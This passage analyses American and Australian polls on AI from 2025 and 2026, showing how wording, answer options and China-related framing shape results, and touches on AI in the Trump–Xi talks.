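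In 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling project, asked voters whether they preferred policies to develop AI as quickly as possible. It repeated the question after asking them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for the fastest development rose by 14 points to 33 percent, but 50 percent still wanted limits.

The same people answered both times, so a different sample can't explain the increase. But respondents who have just read one argument may guess which answer the pollster hopes for. They also didn't read an argument about accidents or loss of control before the second question. A fairer test would give each argument to a random half of the sample. The argument for restraint might shift opinion just as much in the other direction.

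Gallup found a similar effect with weapons. Thirty-nine percent supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent.

| Source and poll | Choice or condition in the question | Faster or for (%) | Careful or against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
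| Balara, Fox News, December 2025 | Stay ahead of countries like China, or manage risks | about 20 | about 80 |
| Gallup, 2025 | Fastest development with fewer rules, or keep the rules | 9 | 79 to 88 by party |
| America's New Majority Project, 2024 or earlier | After considering the threat of Chinese leadership in AI | 33 | 50 |
| Vigers and Lall, Gallup, 2025 | AI weapons, no condition | 39 | 48 |
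| Vigers and Lall, Gallup, 2025 | AI weapons, if other countries have them first | 53 | 32 |

Americans still preferred caution on AI in general whenever poll questions mentioned China, but they did not when the questions were about weapons. This difference may be reasonable, because a rival's weapon is a direct danger and a rival's better chatbot may not be. A question about AI leadership that described the military consequences could therefore produce a much closer result than the Fox News or Change Research polls did.

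### AI and the Trump–Xi meeting

Xi came to the White House on 24 September 2026 for his second state visit to the United States, two months after the Council's fieldwork and five weeks before its brief on AI. Three weeks before the visit, at the launch of the IST survey, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute urged American officials to raise AI in the talks leading up to it. Mauro reports that he wanted detailed discussions on cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and the use of AI in military decisions.

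Brandt and Segal report that the CFR experts most often named a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding international agreement on AI. But in their takeaways article for the Council on Foreign Relations, they called such a deal "a dim prospect" given the state of relations between the two countries.

On the day of the meeting, the Chicago Council released *Trump and Xi Face a New Question* (McGee and Vinjamuri, 2026), a podcast about what the two presidents might agree on. In it, the Financial Times correspondent Patrick McGee said he was "a little more hopeful" than before. He saw room for basic agreements to report AI incidents and keep lines of communication open. He argued that both governments have reason to fear losing control of AI, and that the Chinese leadership's determination to keep political control could make it more interested in safeguards.

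Such agreements would be modest, but they avoid the main objection to restraint because neither country would have to slow down or reveal how its best models work. Even a government trying to win the race could want to be told quickly if a runaway AI agent, rather than a foreign army, had attacked its power grid.

McGee also saw obstacles. China would resist anything that looked like accepting Washington's rules, and American officials make agreement harder when they present cooperation as a way to preserve their lead over an authoritarian rival. In the United States, leading AI companies were asking for safeguards, while the White House worried that these would slow the country down. McGee doubted the evidence behind precise forecasts of human extinction, but also doubted that commercial incentives would be enough to make companies release safe products.

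McGee was also wary of an ambitious deal. Xi can wait, while Trump's wish for a breakthrough could lead him to concede too much, so McGee thought keeping the status quo might be better than a major agreement made from a weak position.

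## Other polls of 2026 and the effect of wording

Other pollsters asked people in 2026 to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. In three American surveys and one Australian survey, the share who gave a negative answer ranged from 37 to 64 percent. Much of that variation comes from differences in the answer choices each pollster offered.

### Four versions of the trade-off question

NBC News (2026) interviewed 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March, most of them by phone. They chose between two statements, that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks or that the risks outweigh the benefits. Fifty-seven percent chose the risks and 34 percent the benefits. Seven percent weren't sure, and 2 percent volunteered "a little of both".

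The polling company Verasight instead asked 1,000 adults how far they agreed with a single statement, "on balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks" (*No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks*, 2026). Thirty-seven percent disagreed, 35 percent agreed, and 27 percent chose the midpoint, "neither agree nor disagree".

*Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that 64 percent of Australians thought AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits, while 34 percent thought the reverse.

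The table compares these results with the one El Baz and Bach report for the Council. All figures are percentages, and the last column excludes respondents who did not take a side.

| Survey | Date and sample | Question and answers offered | Negative | Positive | No side | Negative among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | 27 Feb–3 March, 1,000 US registered voters | Which outweighs the other, benefits or risks? Two answers | 57 | 34 | 9 | 63 |
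| Verasight | 13–18 May, 1,000 US adults | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? Five-point scale from strongly agree to strongly disagree | 37 | 35 | 27 | 51 |
| Chicago Council | 10–21 July, US adults | Are the risks worth the benefits? Two answers and "don't know enough" | 39 | 21 | 40 | 65 |
| Lowy Institute | 2026, Australians | Which outweighs the other, potential benefits or potential risks? Two answers | 64 | 34 | 2 | 65 |

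In NBC's poll, 57 percent of voters were negative about AI, compared with 39 percent of the Council's respondents. Among people who took a side, the figures are 63 percent for NBC and 65 percent for the Council, a difference within sampling error. The don't-know option can therefore account for nearly all of the gap between the two polls.

NBC's result also gives a rough idea of how the Council's undecided 40 percent would divide if someone pressed them. The Council's percentages would match NBC's if 18 points moved from the undecided to the negative side and 13 to the positive side, a split of 58 to 42. That split would leave "worth it" well behind.

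The estimate is rough because NBC interviewed only registered voters, four months earlier, and asked about risks of every kind. Registered voters tend to be richer than other adults, and Quinnipiac University found in April 2025 that richer households were much more favourable to AI. If anything, NBC's question might have produced a slightly more negative result among all adults.

In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, the 19 percent of adults who said they knew hardly anything about AI were somewhat less concerned about it than adults overall, but much less excited. Seventy percent of this group were concerned, compared with 80 percent of all adults, and 12 percent were excited, compared with 35 percent.

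Verasight still differs from the other polls, even excluding the undecided. Across the three American polls, the negative share varies by 20 points among all respondents and by 14 points among those who took a side. Nearly all of the remaining spread is between Verasight and the other two. Its 11-point gap with NBC is more than twice the margin of error for the difference.

The agree-or-disagree format could be partly responsible. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, which survey researchers call acquiescence, and Verasight's statement was favourable to AI. But for acquiescence to explain the whole gap with NBC, nearly one in five people on the negative side would have had to agree with something they didn't believe. The format also reduces agreement in some cases, since a person who thinks the benefits and risks are equal can correctly disagree that the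 benefits are larger.

Verasight's midpoint may matter more. NBC and Verasight found almost the same positive share, but Verasight had 18 points more people on neither side and 20 points fewer on the negative side. The midpoint may have drawn almost only mildly worried people. Verasight's panel may also differ, because it is recruited partly through online targeting rather than a random draw, which may bring in people more comfortable with technology. The two polls differ in format, population and recruitment, so their totals can't show how much each difference contributed.

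### Questions that pollsters repeated

Wording matters less when a pollster repeats a question, because it should affect both results similarly. The Lowy Institute had also asked its question in 2024, when 52 percent of Australians said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and 45 percent said the reverse. Among those who chose either answer, the share who said the risks were greater rose from 54 percent in 2024 to 65 percent in 2026, and the rise appeared across age, education and income groups. The Australian results don't show what Americans think, but they make it less likely that the rise the Council found came only from changes in its questionnaire.

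Quinnipiac has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The table gives the answers in percent.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44 | 55 | 53 |
| More good than harm | 38 | 34 | 34 |
| No opinion | 18 | 11 | 13 |
| More harm, among those with an opinion | 54 | 62 | 61 |

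The 11-point rise in "more harm" between the first two polls is well beyond sampling error. Quinnipiac University reported a margin of ±2.5 points for its 1,562 respondents in 2025, but that figure appears to leave out the design effect. Even if weighting widened the 2025 margin as much as it did the 2026 one, the margin on the change would be about 4.5 points.

The four-point fall in "more good" could be due to chance, but the seven-point fall in "no opinion" is too large for that. Much of the negative side's gain in Quinnipiac's polls therefore coincided with a fall in the share of people without an opinion. The Council's polls also found that opinion became more negative, but their don't-know share hardly changed and the positive share fell by eight points.

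The polls also differ on how much opinion of AI soured. Among people with an opinion, the negative share rose by eight points in Quinnipiac's polls and by 17 in the Council's. The Council's larger rise would make sense if the flash poll's question order had made people unusually favourable to AI in June 2025.

The whole rise in Quinnipiac's polls had happened by March 2026, four months before the Council's interviews, and the September figures were no worse.

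Gallup's series with Bentley University goes back further than the Council's and makes the change look less dramatic. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. If answers to the Council's question would have followed the same path, its 2025 baseline came when opinion of AI was relatively favourable, and a comparison with 2023 might have shown little change.

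Although the overall share returned to 39 percent, adults under 30 went from being less negative than older adults to being more negative. Their "more harm" share was 30 percent in 2023, fell to 27 percent in 2024, then rose to 36 percent and, by 2026, to 47 percent. If this group is about a fifth of all adults, the share among older adults must have fallen from about 42 percent in 2023 to about 37 percent in 2026.

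Not all of Gallup's other questions show a return to 2023 levels. Seventy-nine percent now expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025 and 75 percent before that. The share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent in a year but remained above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

Anger has grown too. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 30 percent of Americans described themselves as angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19 percent in late 2024. Half said they were worried, as did 48 percent of people who use AI every day, so the worry isn't limited to people who avoid the technology.

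### What a few words can do

Quinnipiac's polls also contain an accidental example of the effect of wording. In April 2025 it asked about AI and "medical advances", and 59 percent expected more good than harm while 24 percent expected more harm. In March 2026 it asked about "health care", and 43 percent expected more good while 45 percent expected more harm.

The "more harm" share was 21 points higher than the year before, nearly twice the rise for daily life. Some of the increase may be real, but an advance is by definition an improvement, while health care also includes things people dislike, such as AI screening insurance claims, which made 71 percent uncomfortable in 2025. Quinnipiac University rightly did not present the two results as a trend.

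Whether a question asks about the present or the future may also matter. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which voters who thought AI hurts people's daily lives outnumbered those who thought it helps by only five points. In Quinnipiac's poll a month earlier, the negative answer led by 21 points. Fox News seems to have asked about the effects of AI now, while Quinnipiac asked what AI "will do". People who have had good experiences with chatbots so far can still expect AI to cause harm later.

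Fox's poll covered several subjects, and the results differed more between subjects than between most pollsters. Negative answers led positive ones by 15 points on the national economy, 35 on job creation and 50 on privacy. Respondents to a general question each decide which of these subjects to think about.

The share of people who choose an answer that avoids taking a side can also vary greatly by subject. When NBC News asked voters which party would deal better with AI, 20 percent chose the Republicans and 19 percent the Democrats, while 57 percent chose one of two options that favored neither party: that the parties were about the same or that neither was good. On the economy, only 19 percent of the same voters chose one of those options.

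### The polls of September and October

Opinion could have changed after the Council's last interview on 21 July. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in that day. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes how, in September, leaders of companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump rejected the idea because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Xi visited Washington on 24 September.

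Pollsters responded by asking more about the speed of AI development and its dangers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Americans were hopeful about scientific advances but more pessimistic than optimistic overall.

Quinnipiac University got a similar answer in the poll it released on 30 September. Respondents were given four options for American AI companies. 47 percent said the companies should slow down, and 30 percent said they should stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". That wording describes a temporary pause, so even the 30 percent may include many people who want development to resume.

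In the same poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. The mention of a slowdown is a weaker test of support than it seems, because 77 percent wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway and would hardly see a delay as a drawback.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned and 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. The question asked only about what AI "could potentially" do, and a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. The poll is good evidence that most people no longer find the idea absurd, but it doesn't show that they expect it to happen.

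A condition in the question can also make respondents seem more alarmed. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who trusted companies to build those safeguards could agree and still not be worried about AI.

Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before the summer's incidents and warnings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held this view in February. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, the figure was 64 percent, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

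| Answer | Pew, February 2026 (%) | AP-NORC, September 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63 | 64 |
| About right | 19 | 27 |
| Too slow | 2 | 8 |
| Not sure | 16 | |

The two polls show how a don't-know option can affect one answer more than another. Sixteen percent told Pew they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose "too fast," "about right" or "too slow." If the public's views were the same both times, most of the unsure would have said "about right" or "too slow" when they had to choose. In that case, leaving out the unsure would make the "too fast" share appear to fall from 75 to 65 percent even though opinion hadn't changed.

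AP-NORC also asked what the government should prioritize. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave promoting innovation that rating. Respondents could rate every goal highly, so the ratings don't show which goal they would give up if two conflicted.

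Some people objected to the industry's long-term aim as well as its speed. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 30 October 2026) reported that more than half of US voters in a new study opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. This is compatible with wanting to slow AI without stopping it, since a voter can oppose superintelligence and still want better medical software.

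These results show no clear effect of the summer's events. Views of AI's effect on daily life were no worse in September than in March, and the share who thought AI was developing too fast was about the same as in February. But neither question is well suited to detecting a new fear of AI agents escaping control, because people could have that fear without changing what they expect from AI in their daily lives. YouGov did describe concerns as rising quickly in mid-September. The Council's July figures are probably still a fair guide to Americans' overall view of AI, but a less certain guide to how many see it as a critical threat.

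### Roser's comparison of five surveys

In November, Roser compared five American surveys to see whether the result depended on the wording. He included only surveys based on probability samples, with interviews running from March to October 2026. Opt-in panels can produce very inaccurate results, and he cites one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked the same question on its randomly recruited panel and found 3 percent.

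All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI, but the margin varied greatly, as the percentages from three of them show.

| Survey | Negative | Middle answer | Positive | Negative among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June: more concerned or more excited | 52 | 37 | 9 | 85 |
| Gallup, May: more harm or more good | 39 | 52 | 9 | 81 |
| Quinnipiac University, March: more harm or more good in daily life | 55 | not offered | 34 | 62 |

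Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked whether AI does more harm or more good, but Gallup also let people say that it does equal amounts of each. Gallup's negative share was 16 points lower than Quinnipiac's, and its positive share was 25 points lower. The middle answer seems to have drawn more people with a favourable view than with an unfavourable one, perhaps because many people with a favourable view also see harms. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 35 percent were excited about AI and 80 percent were concerned, so at least 15 percent were both.

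Leaving out people who took no side does not always make polls comparable. It works well for the Council and NBC polls, where "don't know" seems to have drawn people from both sides in similar proportions. In Gallup's poll, 39 percent of all respondents see more harm than good, but the share rises to 81 percent when those who took no side are left out. The Council's 65 percent and Gallup's 81 percent describe different groups of people, so the gap between them is not evidence that Gallup's respondents were more hostile.

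Strong feelings were even more one-sided. In the latest of the five surveys, which Ipsos conducted on its KnowledgePanel from 9 to 13 October, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent extremely good.

Roser's title, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, is a little broader than his evidence. The two sides were almost level in the Council's June 2025 flash poll, also on a probability-based panel, and equally close in Verasight's May 2026 poll. Both results are ties within sampling error, so they are exceptions to Roser's claim but don't show that more Americans are positive. Quinnipiac found a clear positive majority when it asked about medical advances in 2025, but that question was about one use of AI, and Roser's claim is about the technology as a whole.
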